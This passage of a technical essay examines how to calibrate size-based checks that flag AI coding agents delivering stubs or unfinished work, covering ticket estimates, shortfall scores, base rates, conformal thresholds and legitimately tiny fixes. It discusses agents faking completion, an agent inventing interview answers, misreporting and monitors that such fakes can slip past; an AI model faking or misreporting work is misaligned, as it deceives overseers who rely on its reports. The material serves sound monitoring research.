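|---|---|---|---|
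| 10 | 32 | 8 | 21% |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 79 | 92% |

The check flags an honest solution to the short task that happens to be three lines shorter than usual, yet an agent can omit nine-tenths of the work on the long task without being flagged. The check is therefore weakest on long, hard tasks, where a team is likely to need it most.

Some compression in the estimates is a normal result of uncertainty. When a ticket gives few clues, the best guess stays near the typical size, so a task that turns out to be very short will usually have been overestimated. If the estimates are as accurate as the available information allows, stretching them back out would make them worse. Their compression exponent is then r squared, where r is their correlation with the actual values on the logarithmic scale. With the correlations from the JIRA test, that would be 0.21 for Claude and 0.45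 for the developers.

A better test sorts the tasks by estimate instead of by actual size. If tasks estimated at 40 lines have a median actual size of 40, estimates of that size need no correction. Otherwise, the team should fit a new line that predicts actual size from the estimate, because rearranging the equation above would give a different line. Even after this correction, most flags on honest work will come from tasks that were smaller than their tickets suggested. Reducing these flags requires more information about each ticket, such as the diffs from similar past tasks.

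Newer models show less compression, at least when they estimate their own running time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents in separate runs. The exponent was 0.89 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. But the tasks ranged from exam questions to automated research, and in an earlier trial on a single benchmark, forecasts bunched towards the middle. A team's bug fixes are probably more like the single benchmark than like this wide mix of tasks.

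The forecasts were also typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports a similar bias in older models, whose median estimates were four to six times the actual time because they gave human-scale durations to tasks that took them seconds. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 estimated about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself. A prompt that asks for an expected size should therefore specify whether a person or an agent will write the code.

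### Estimates that come after the diff

Some of the best results for language models come from a different task, estimating effort after seeing the finished work. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised each transcript but kept the code diffs, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by its staff. The model's were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and usually higher, with a logarithmic correlation of 0.83.

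That is far above the 0.46 in the JIRA test, but the figures are not comparable. METR's model had seen the agent's output, and METR compared the model's estimates with other people's estimates instead of recorded times. The model's estimates also depended partly on the amount of code. For one staff member, lines committed per day explained about 46% of the variation in estimated time.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. Three models estimated the effort behind each request from its description, its line counts and a sample of its diff. They ranked the requests almost identically, with pairwise correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI had no recorded times to show which model was closest, and models that read the same diff can make the same errors.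 Because the estimates differ in scale, a team that switches estimating models needs to calibrate again.

An estimate made this way measures the effort behind whatever the agent delivered, so it is not a prior, which has to come from the ticket alone. If a ticket asked for a payment system and the agent wrote a stub, the model would estimate the time needed to write the stub, and the output would look as large as expected.

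The two kinds of estimate might still work well together. One call to a model would estimate the hours from the ticket before the agent starts, and a separate call would estimate them from the diff alone. If the first estimate were six hours and the second twenty minutes, the 18-fold difference would raise a flag. This design is an inference from the two lines of research, and neither METR nor Epoch AI tested it. Its main advantage is that the second estimate can account for difficulty, unlike a line count. In its prompt, Epoch AI warns that a 500-line mechanical rename is fast while a 60-line change to subtle concurrent code can take a day.

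The comparison would do badly on a one-character fix that took hours to find. It could also miss a fake that looks complete, since Epoch AI's prompt tells the models to treat the diff as successful work. The team would need to learn the normal gap between the two estimates on honest work, because ticket estimates bunch towards the middle and METR's estimates from finished work tended to be too high.

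### A procedure for calibration

No study described here calibrated a size check from start to finish. The procedure below combines their advice with ordinary statistical practice.

The team first chooses a reference class of finished tasks that match the new one in type, code base and agent configuration. The unit must match too, so that the team doesn't compare a commit with a whole pull request. A label such as "feature" may be too broad. Shayanfar and colleagues compared their five collections on how widely the changes spread through the code, how much they added relative to what they removed, and how central and complex the affected code was. Every pair of collections differed on at least two of these, including pairs with the same label. They measured these properties from finished solutions. A new ticket has no solution yet, so the team has to rely on clues such as the component the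 ticket names. Narrowing the class makes the examples more relevant but leaves fewer of them.

Next, someone verifies the tasks in the class by running tests that cover the request and reading the diffs. For each verified task, the team computes the ratio of lines delivered to lines estimated from the ticket. Suppose the median ratio across 200 tasks is 1.5, and 5% of the ratios are below 0.3. A new ticket estimated at 40 lines then has a calibrated median of 60 lines, and only about one honest solution in twenty should have fewer than 12. Taking the lower limit directly from the data avoids assuming a bell curve, which may fit badly among the very small outputs that matter most. If the ratio varies with the size of the estimate, the team should fit a line instead of using a single median.

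The limit then needs to be tested on verified tasks that were not used to fit it, preferably later ones, because the check will always be applied to future work. If the limit is right, about 5 tasks in 100 will fall below it, but any number from 1 to 10 is consistent with chance. A test on 100 tasks can therefore detect only a badly wrong limit. Counting separately for each task type and for small and large tasks also helps, because an overall rate of 5% could consist of 10% on small tasks and none on large ones, as compression would tend to produce.

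The fit stops being reliable when the model, scaffold, instructions or tools change, so the team needs to record all four for every task. Published medians go out of date quickly for the same reason. The agents' pull requests in AIDev end in July 2025 and AgentPack ends in October 2025, several generations of models ago. When a new model arrives, a team can run it on a fixed set of past tickets and compare its outputs with the old model's. This isolates the effect of the change much faster than waiting for new work to accumulate.

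### Fakes and rejections in the baseline

Undetected fakes in the baseline lower the limit that should catch them. Suppose honest solutions have a median of 100 lines and typically vary by a factor of two, so a limit that flags the smallest 5% would be about 32 lines. If 2% of the baseline consists of stubs of ten lines or fewer, the limit drops to about 27 lines, which does little harm. If stubs make up 5%, they fill the bottom 5% of the baseline and the limit drops to about ten lines. An agent that delivers 20 lines of an unfinished feature would then pass. The median only falls from 100 to 96 lines, so a team watching the median would hardly notice.

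The damage comes from the smallest outputs, so a team with limited time should verify those most carefully. Verification needs to go beyond the existing tests, because Shayanfar and colleagues cite studies in which patches passed a benchmark's tests but failed the developers' broader ones.

Calibrating only on accepted work is convenient because the records already exist, but it can skew the estimate. Reviewers let some fakes through and reject some honest work, sometimes for reasons that may be related to its size. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 23% of the agents' closed pull requests never merged, compared with 17% of the people's. If reviewers distrust short solutions, correct short solutions will be missing from the baseline and the limit will be too high.

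A size check can create the same bias by itself if a team discards every flagged result and refits the limit on the rest. In the example above, even with no fakes, the limit rises from 32 lines to about 41 after one round and about 48 after the next. Each round flags honest solutions that the previous one would have passed. CleverAgents' three-line floor could likewise keep honest two-line fixes out of the project's history. To prevent this, the team has to investigate flagged and rejected results, or at least a random sample of them, and put the honest ones back into the baseline. If it checks only a sample, it should weight the honest results to account for the unchecked ones. For example, a team that investigates one flagged result in five would count each honest one five times.

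## Turning an expected size into a flag

With a calibrated estimate, a team knows roughly how large an honest solution should be and how much honest solutions vary. It still has to decide when a particular result is small enough to check. The shortfall score measures the gap between the expected and delivered sizes in units of the usual variation:

z = (ln y − ln m) / s

Here y is the number of lines the agent delivered, m is the predicted median, and s is the standard deviation of the sizes of honest solutions around the prediction, on the natural-log scale. A score of 0 means the result is as large as expected, and a score of −2 means it is two standard deviations smaller than expected. If the sizes of honest solutions follow a bell curve on this scale, the score can be converted into the share of honest solutions that would be at least as small.

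Suppose a ticket has an expected median of 120 lines and the agent delivers 6. That is one-twentieth of the expected size, a ratio whose natural logarithm is about −3.0. If s is 0.9, honest solutions typically differ from the prediction by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. The score is then −3.0 / 0.9, or about −3.3, and only about 0.04% of honest solutions would be this small.

### What the spread has to include

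An honest solution can fall short of the prediction because the programmer found a compact way to write it, or because the estimator misjudged the task. If these two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the spread is the root of the summed squares:

s = √(s_estimator² + s_solutions²)

Suppose the 0.9 in the example covered only the variation among honest solutions, and the estimator's error also has a spread of 0.9. The combined spread is then 1.27, and the score for the same six lines is about −2.35. About 0.9% of honest solutions would be this small, roughly twenty times the earlier share.

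Regression forecasts follow the same logic. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains that the variance of a forecast for one new case is the natural variation between cases plus the error in estimating their average. More data shrinks only the estimation error. But if the 120-line median and the 0.9 spread came from just five past tasks, both would be uncertain, and allowing for that would raise the estimated share of honest solutions this small from 0.04% to about 2%.

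Teams should avoid counting the estimator's error twice. The calibration procedure uses the ratio of delivered to estimated lines on past tasks, and that ratio already reflects both sources. The formula is for teams that have measured the two sources separately, for instance by comparing several honest solutions to the same ticket.

Even with the right spread, the far end of the curve is guesswork. A share of 0.04% is about one solution in 2,300, and a team with 200 verified tasks cannot check a rate that low. If one honest solution in a hundred is a tiny fix that nobody could have foreseen from the ticket, the true share is about 1%, not 0.04%. The score is therefore more reliable for ranking results than for assigning them exact probabilities.

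### From a small output to the chance of undone work

The chance that the agent skipped the work also depends on how often agents skip work, so it can be far below 99.1% even when only 0.9% of honest solutions are as small as this one. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, used for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

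Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged result is undone:

P(undone | flag) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

In this formula, b is the base rate of undone work, d is the share of undone work that gets flagged, and f is the share of honest work that gets flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 results and the base rate is 2%, roughly the rate of serious misreporting in everyday coding. Then 20 results are undone and 980 are honest. A strict flag that catches half the undone work and 1% of the honest work flags 10 undone results and about 10 honest ones, so it is right about half the time. A looser flag that catches 60% of the undone work and 5% of the honest work flags 12 undone results and 49 honest ones, so it finds two more undone results but raises about 39 more false alarms, and is right about a fifth of the time.

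The likelihood ratio, d/f, is how many times more often undone work raises the flag than honest work does. Multiplying it by the initial odds gives the odds after a flag. Here the initial odds are 1 to 49, and the strict flag's ratio of 50 makes them about even. A team that already catches half the fakes can at most double the ratio by catching more, because d cannot exceed 1, but reducing false positives can raise the ratio without limit. Axelsson found this in computer security. He considered a system with a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one innocent record in 100,000. He expected staff who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

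Higher base rates improve the picture for flagged results and worsen it for the rest:

| Base rate | Strict flag is right | Looser flag is right | Undone work among results the strict flag passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 85% | 57% | 5% |
| 30% | 96% | 84% | 18% |

The table assumes that both flags work equally well at every base rate, which probably overstates their accuracy on long tasks, where estimates tend to be compressed. Even so, at a base rate of 30%, nearly one in five results that pass the strict flag is unfinished.

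A test set full of failures can make a detector look far better than it will be in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor to detect when customer-service agents stop early without reporting an error. It uses the model's internal activations, tool errors and the wording of the transcript, rather than output size, to flag runs that look unlike successful ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, it caught 63% of the failures, and 98% of its flags were right, but 87% of the test runs were failures. If 5% of runs failed, only 25% of the flags would be right, and if 1% failed, only 6%. Tightening the threshold to flag 5% of good runs would raise these figures to 38% and 10%.

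*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions by language models, deals with the problem by reporting results at an assumed base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most a quarter of the unethical actions and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that just meets both conditions flags about 2.8% of innocent cases. At a base rate of 2%, it could flag only about 0.7%.

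These calculations treat every flag alike, but a six-line result is stronger evidence than one that barely crosses the threshold. A team can account for this by comparing how common that size is among undone and honest results. Nobody has measured the sizes of undone work, so this example assumes that half of it consists of stubs with a median of ten lines and a log-scale spread of 1, while the other half is as large as honest work. At a base rate of 2%, the chance that the six-line result is undone is about two in three with the 0.9 spread and about one in six with the 1.27 spread. Leaving the estimator's error out of s would therefore make that chance look about four times as high as it should.

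### Ways to set the threshold

A fixed floor, such as CleverAgents' three-line rule, is the easiest to explain and needs no history. But with a spread of 1.27, it would flag about 0.2% of honest solutions to the 120-line ticket and roughly 40% of those to a ticket with a median of four lines. It would also pass the six-line stub.

A quantile threshold flags a chosen share of honest solutions, as the 5% limit in the calibration procedure does. For the 120-line ticket with a spread of 1.27, the lowest 5% of honest solutions have fewer than about 15 lines and the lowest 1% have about 6 or fewer. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold this way, using only successful runs. A team can set such a threshold without examples of undone work, which are hard to collect. But the quantile sets only the false-positive rate, not how many fakes the check will catch or how many of its flags will be right.

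A conformal bound is a version of the quantile with a guarantee for limited data. The team calculates the shortfall score for n verified honest results that it did not use to fit the estimates, then gives each new result a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + the number of verified results with a score at least as low) / (n + 1)

The method flags the result if p is at or below a chosen limit. With 199 verified results, one of which scored as low as the new one, p is 2/200, or 1%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that if a new honest result comes from the same distribution as the verified ones, the chance of flagging it is no higher than the limit, whatever the shape of the distribution.

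The guarantee holds on average over all the verified sets a team might have collected, and Bates and colleagues warn that a team with an unlucky set can consistently exceed the limit. With 199 verified results and a limit of 5%, about two-thirds of teams would have a true false-positive rate between 3.5% and 6.5%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of verified results, so a team with 99 can never flag anything at a limit of 0.5%. Reaching the 0.04% in the first example would take about 2,500 verified results.

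Like any limit fitted to past work, a conformal bound usually misses more fakes when the verified set contains undetected ones, and it flags too much honest work when every suspicious-looking result has been deleted from that set. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) recommend avoiding both problems by inspecting a small number of the most extreme results, such as 50, and removing only the confirmed fakes.

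Conformal p-values can also help a team control the share of flags that are wrong, which matters more to reviewers than the false-positive rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for handling many tests at once, still works with them. The team chooses q, the share of wrong flags it will tolerate on average, and ranks a batch of N results from the smallest p-value to the largest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most q × k/N, and flags the first k results. In a batch of 1,000 with q at 50%, the procedure flags 20 results if the twentieth p-value is 0.01 or less. That is about what the strict flag did at a base rate of 2%, but here the team doesn't need to know the base rate. With q at 10%, flagging ten results requires a tenth p-value of 0.001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 999 verified results.

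A cost-weighted threshold starts from what a mistake costs. Assuming that a review would uncover the problem, it is worthwhile when:

P(undone) > cost of a review / cost of missing undone work

If a review takes 15 minutes and missing a stub leads to five hours of debugging later, the team should review any result with more than a 5% chance of being unfinished. The six-line result qualifies under either spread. If the code is a throwaway prototype and a miss leads to only half an hour of debugging, the threshold rises to 50%, and the six-line result qualifies only under the 0.9 spread. A false positive is more wasteful when a flag triggers an automatic rerun instead of a review, as under CleverAgents' rule.

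In principle this is the best of the four methods, because it is the only one that uses everything relevant to the decision. But it requires the two numbers teams are least likely to have, the base rate and the sizes of undone work. A practical compromise is to rank results by score and review as many as time allows. Naagarajan and Streif also advise choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Suspicious diffs are short by definition, so a reviewer can read them more quickly than most alerts, although working out whether the work is complete may take longer.

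### Tasks that state their own minimum

Some tickets set a minimum that a team can check without estimating how much honest solutions vary. If a ticket asks for translations into twelve named languages and the agent delivers eleven, one is missing. The shortfall score would not detect this, because a result eleven-twelfths of the expected size scores about −0.07 with a spread of 1.27, which is ordinary. This hard floor comes from the wording of the task, so a team can apply it to the first ticket it gives an agent.

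When a task names the items to produce, the check should count those items, because converting them to a minimum number of lines makes the check weaker. Twelve translations need at least twelve lines, but an agent could exceed that with one long translation and nothing else.

Hard floors can still flag honest work. One of the twelve translations may already exist. If the ticket lists twelve input fields to validate, a good programmer may write one loop that handles them all, and a script looking for twelve separate changes will find only one. The ticket may also be wrong. If it names a field that no longer exists, the right response is to validate the other eleven and explain why. Even the most basic floor, that a bug fix must change some functional code, fails when someone else has already fixed the bug or when the fault is in a setting stored outside the code base.

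Meeting the floor also doesn't mean that the agent did the work. Twelve empty translation files would satisfy a simple count, as would the sixteen interview answers that a planning agent invented in one of the overselling cases. A hard floor is best treated as a flag that fires rarely and is usually right when it does. If it flagged 10% of undone work and 0.1% of honest work, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 2%, which is better than the strict statistical flag. A team can run both, since the floor catches specific omissions when a ticket states how much to deliver, and the score covers tickets that don't.

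### Rapid guessing in educational tests

Educational researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some click through the questions without trying. Their answers look like any others, but the computer records how long each one took. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a measure proposed by Wise and Kong called response time effort. Each question has a minimum time, any faster answer counts as a rapid guess, and the measure is the share of questions on which the person took long enough. People with lower scores on this measure tend to do worse on the test. Wise's 2017 review of the field, *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, concluded that very short response times indicate disengagement in high-stakes tests as well.

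This research concerns time spent, a kind of process effort, but the problem of setting a threshold and most of the solutions are the same. Some researchers still use a fixed floor. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared several methods for a new test and chose five seconds for every question. A common alternative, which *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* attributes to Wise and Ma, sets the threshold at 10%, 15% or 20% of the average time for each question. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, the 10% version produced thresholds from 1.8 to 5.2 seconds. Wise and Gao extended the idea to skipped questions and perfunctory written answers, which are closer to an agent's stub. Their threshold was 10% of the average time or ten seconds, whichever was lower.

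Whether the 10% rule is safe to copy depends on the spread. On the 120-line ticket, it would flag anything below 12 lines. That would include about 0.5% of honest solutions with a spread of 0.9, and about 3.5% with a spread of 1.27. Response times vary much less. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, based on data from a vocabulary test, in which the response times of people who were trying had a log-scale spread of 0.5. At that spread, the 10% rule would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000.

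Holopainen and colleagues knew which simulated answers were guesses, so they measured how often different thresholds misclassified answers. Accuracy depended on how much the response times of guesses and honest answers overlapped. When guesses typically took 0.09 seconds and honest answers 1.8 seconds, and a tenth of the answers were guesses, the best possible threshold misclassified 1.5% of all answers. When guesses typically took 0.67 seconds instead, it misclassified 6% of all answers and missed more than half of the guesses.

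In that harder case, the methods' trade-offs differed widely. The most accurate method fits two overlapping curves to the response times, one for guesses and one for honest answers, and puts the threshold at the low point between their peaks. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them guesses, it flagged about 33 guesses and one honest answer. Another method, designed to produce equal numbers of missed guesses and false alarms, flagged about 54 guesses and 45 honest answers. A researcher who cared mainly about removing guesses might prefer the second method, even though it made more errors in total.

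Some methods also detect guessing when nobody is guessing. One looks for the response time at which accuracy rises above chance, and it set a threshold in 13.6% of the simulations in which everyone was trying. The curve-fitting methods almost never set one in those simulations, because they first tested whether two groups explained the data better than one. A team could run the same test on the sizes of agents' outputs, but it would need a long history. The smallest group of guesses in the simulation was 25 out of 500 answers, while a team with 200 results and a 2% base rate of undone work would have only about four undone tasks.

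Simulated answers fit the researchers' assumptions better than real ones do. In an earlier experiment with real people, Holopainen's group used each person's basic reaction time to help judge which answers were guesses. The methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of the answers.

Researchers who study exams can also adjust for the person. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* uses a score that subtracts both the question's average log time and the examinee's average before dividing by the standard deviation. A similar score for agents would subtract each agent's usual shortfall, so that a terse model isn't constantly flagged. But if an agent regularly skips work, this adjustment would hide the skipped work, so the usual shortfall should be calculated only from verified results.

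The way researchers validate their thresholds is more useful to borrow. On a multiple-choice test, guesses should be right about as often as chance predicts. If answers below the threshold are right much more often than that, some of the test-takers who gave them were trying, and the threshold is too high. A team can similarly check whether results below its size threshold fail independent tests more often than larger ones.

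This kind of check showed the limits of response-time thresholds on more complex problems. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* looked for thresholds on 11 questions that involved working with a simulation. Only two questions had a possible threshold. One, at six seconds, flagged one person, and the other, at eight seconds, flagged eight. On most of the questions, even very fast answers were fairly often correct. Software tasks are probably more like these simulations than like a vocabulary test, because someone who understands the problem can often solve it with very little code.

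## Correct solutions that are very short

Most false positives come from tickets that sound like more work than they are, where the correct solution takes two lines of code or none. Lowering the threshold removes some of these flags but also lets more stubs through, because a complete two-line fix and a two-line stub are the same size.

### Where they come from

Some serious bugs have a tiny cause. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a fault in a student's program for a simulated anti-missile system. The program passed the coordinates of three points to a function, but the fourth value had the wrong index:

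```diff
- sam3pts(x[i], y[i], x[j], y[i], x[k], y[k]);
+ sam3pts(x[i], y[i], x[j], y[j], x[k], y[k]);
```

The program had passed 200 acceptance tests, then failed 1,297 of a million further ones because of this mistake. A user might report that the system occasionally misjudges a radar track, which sounds like it needs a lot of new code. The repair changes one character, so CleverAgents' three-line floor would reject it. An agent that never found the cause might add thirty lines to detect odd results and recalculate them. That patch would be worse, but its size would be much closer to what the ticket had led the team to expect.

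An agent can also keep a change short by calling code that already exists. If a ticket asks for a new form to validate postal addresses and another form already does so, one extra call may be enough. A model that has only read the ticket would not expect so small a change, though a developer who knows the code base would. DAPLab saw an agent do the opposite and write out a string-comparison algorithm by hand instead of importing it. A size check would be less likely to flag the handwritten version than the import.

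Configuration changes are often just as small. Raising an upload limit may mean changing one value in a settings file, and a tool that counts only source code changes will miss it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, ignore files without a code extension when they decide whether an agent's patch is empty. This suits their experiment, but a team that copied the rule would probably record a correct settings change as an empty patch.

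A prior can allow for very short correct solutions if it has two peaks. Suppose that 10% of honest fixes for a certain kind of ticket are two lines long and the rest have a median of 60 lines. A two-line result then falls within the smallest 10% of honest work, whereas under a prior with a single peak it might look like a one-in-a-thousand event. The two-peaked prior is more accurate, but it also makes a two-line stub look normal. To make stubs easier to catch again, a team could ask someone who knows the code whether a small fix is likely.

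### How much programs for one specification differ

In each of three studies, several people or companies independently built the same thing. The line counts of their solutions help separate the variation among correct solutions from the estimator's mistakes.

| Study | What was built | Lines, shortest to longest | Log-scale spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 Pascal programs | 327 to 1,004 | about 0.28 |
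| Prechelt, within one language | 80 programs in seven languages | 42 to 614 overall | 0.44 |
| Prechelt, all languages together | the same 80 programs | 42 to 614 | 0.68 |
| Anda and colleagues | 4 web systems | 10,815 to 29,880 | 0.48 |

Knight and Leveson give only the range for their 27 programs, so this estimate of the spread is rough. Among 27 values that follow a bell curve, the largest and smallest are typically about four standard deviations apart. The natural logarithm of 1,004/327 is 1.12, so the estimated standard deviation on the log scale is a quarter of that, or 0.28.

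*An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (Prechelt, 2000) lists the length of every program written to turn telephone numbers into words using a dictionary. Students wrote the C, C++ and Java versions in a controlled experiment, and volunteers from online forums sent in the rest. Calculated from the listed lengths, the shortest program in every language was at least 43% as long as the median.

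Program length depended more on the language than on the programmer. The median was 82 lines in Python and about 245 in Java. With a prior fitted to the Java programs, a typical Python solution would have had a shortfall score of about −2.4, in the lowest 1%. Prechelt attributes the shorter programs to reuse. Nearly all the volunteers stored the dictionary in their languages' built-in hash tables, which handled most of the searching. The C, C++ and Java programmers wrote the search themselves, although the Java and C++ libraries also included hash tables. A Java programmer who had used one would probably have written an unusually short, correct program.

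Length was a poor predictor of whether a program worked. The shortest of the 80 programs, at 42 lines of Python, gave the right output for every test input. Its programmer reported spending 5.5 hours on it, more than any other Python programmer. The longest Python program had 225 lines and crashed on telephone numbers that contained no digits. Six programs got fewer than half of the main test's outputs right, and three of those were longer than the median for their language.

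The largest systems come from *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus. They invited 81 Norwegian companies to bid on a web-based system for tracking research studies, received 35 bids, and paid four companies to build it separately. The four systems had nearly the same features, but company B's had 29,880 lines while the others had between 10,815 and 12,550. Counting only Java code raises the spread from 0.48 to 0.70, mostly because company C put almost half of its code into web page templates. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only four systems.

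Two experts who reviewed the code thought company B's design was too complex for the job. Anda and colleagues suspect that the company took its method from a textbook because it believed the customer expected this. Company C, which wrote the smallest system, had allotted few resources to the project, and its system had poor reliability. Its small size was therefore a sign of less careful work, but the system did work, and it would not have been flagged as too small compared with A's and D's.

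Correct programs for the same detailed specification vary only moderately in length. With a spread of 0.44, fewer than one correct solution in a thousand would be less than a quarter of the median length. The estimator's error is likely to be the larger problem. If it has a spread of 0.9, as in the earlier example, adding 0.44 for the variation among solutions raises the total only to 1.0. Better estimates would therefore reduce false positives much more than getting agents to write in a uniform style.

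These figures probably understate the variation among everyday tickets. The programmers started from scratch, so they had no existing function to call, no setting to change and no old code to delete. Most of them also worked from a specification far more detailed than a typical ticket. Prechelt's announcement to the volunteers mentioned that program length would be compared, which may have encouraged shorter scripts.

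### Why there is no general minimum

A team might hope to replace these statistics with a hard lower limit, the length of the shortest program that does the job. When the job is to print a given text x and then stop, mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). It depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes K by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every text.

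No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to search all possible texts in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds, say, a billion characters. The second program would be far shorter than a billion characters, yet it would print a text that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

Gregory Chaitin extended this argument from computing to proving. His theorem applies to any formal system of mathematics whose axioms are consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular x. If it could, a short program could search the proofs for such a statement and print the x it found. For a large enough L, that program would be shorter than L, which contradicts the statement. Yet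 K(x) is greater than L for all but finitely many texts. Upper limits are much easier to prove, since a 50-line program that prints x shows that 50 lines are enough.

These results rule out a size check that computes the smallest correct solution to any given task. They also rule out proofs of arbitrarily high minimum sizes for particular outputs. L is roughly the length of a program that searches through proofs, and a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check proofs in standard mathematics. So nobody can prove that a particular feature needs at least 5,000 lines, if "needs" means that no shorter program could do it, however cleverly compressed.

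Exact minimums can still be found for particular small tasks. In the anti-missile program, the minimum is one changed character, because the unchanged code fails a test and changing one character fixes it. The minimum is also computable in principle if "correct" means passing a finite set of tests within a time limit, since a computer could try every shorter program and stop each one when its time ran out. In practice, this is infeasible for all but the tiniest programs because there are about 4 × 10^39 possible texts of 20 ordinary keyboard characters. Hard floors, such as a count of twelve translations, avoid this problem.

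The theorems do not undermine an expected-effort prior, because programmers don't try to write the shortest possible program. A clever two-line solution may exist for a ticket that almost everyone solves in 100 lines, and the prior only has to reflect how rarely anyone finds it. The theorems do limit what a team can conclude from a flag, because for most tickets nobody can show from the size alone that the delivered code is too short to be correct.

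### When the right change is no change

A bug report may describe a problem that someone has already fixed, in which case the correct patch is empty. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents recognise this. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the known fix to each, and gave the agents the original bug report. An agent succeeded if it left the working code alone, though it could add tests or edit comments and documentation. Five models from late 2025 and early 2026 made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

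A minimum-size rule would reward these needless edits. If an agent correctly left the code alone, its attempt would contain no functional lines, so CleverAgents' rule would discard it and start another. If attempts were independent, even an agent that made a needless edit in only 35% of them would make at least one within three attempts in 73% of cases. If 5% of tickets were stale and 2% of tasks were left undone, correct empty patches could easily outnumber the undone tasks.

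The wording of the task affected the results greatly, which makes the pressure from such a rule more worrying:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

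Under the last two instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognised in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs that the bug was gone, but the instructions differed in how often it then left the code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing can count as success, and a rule that discards small diffs teaches them the opposite.

But accepting every empty patch would be a mistake too. In another experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a weaker model's failed fix to 150 tasks, so the bug remained but the code looked as if someone had dealt with it. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The instruction that had worked well on stale reports raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. Flagging empty diffs would have produced almost no false alarms on these tasks, but every such flag on the stale reports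 would have been a false alarm.

Since an empty diff looks the same in both situations, the team needs other evidence. It could let agents close a ticket as "already fixed" if they supply a test that fails on an old version of the code and passes on the current one. In Sonnet 4.6's runs with the plain bug report, 69.2% of agents that correctly left the code alone added a test for the issue without being asked, compared with 41.4% of those that made unwanted edits. Counting test lines would make some correct results look less empty, but would also credit an agent that wrote tests for a feature and never built it.

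### When the right change removes code

Agents also tend to delete less code than developers do. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from five models with the developers' own fixes on 197 SWE-bench Verified tasks that required some deletion and where all five models passed the tests. On an average task, the models kept 28% to 35% of the lines the developer had removed.

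Often the model had kept the old logic and added a condition to bypass it. In one example, a developer deleted an obsolete assignment, while a model moved it into an `else` branch. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern Guard-and-Go and found it in 29% of the patches that passed. The median passing Guard-and-Go patch was 1.67 times as large as the developer's, but this varied by model. GLM-4.6's were larger than the developer's 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5's were larger only 33% of the time.

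The developer's patch isn't the only correct one, so leaving in a line that the developer removed is not always an error. For a stricter test, Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote checks for 34 tasks. Each check fails if a particular piece of obsolete code is still there. Four newer models made 86 attempts that passed the original tests, and 29 of those failed the new checks. A size check would also have missed the leftover code, because keeping it usually makes the patch bigger.

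The models still struggled when deletion was the whole task. For a benchmark called CanItDelete, Ebrahimi and colleagues collected 200 real changes that only removed code, each in at least three separate places. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79% correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 74%. The weakest of the twelve models got 18%. When models failed, they mostly left some of the code behind, though GPT-5.6 Sol more often deleted everything it should have and also some code it should have kept.

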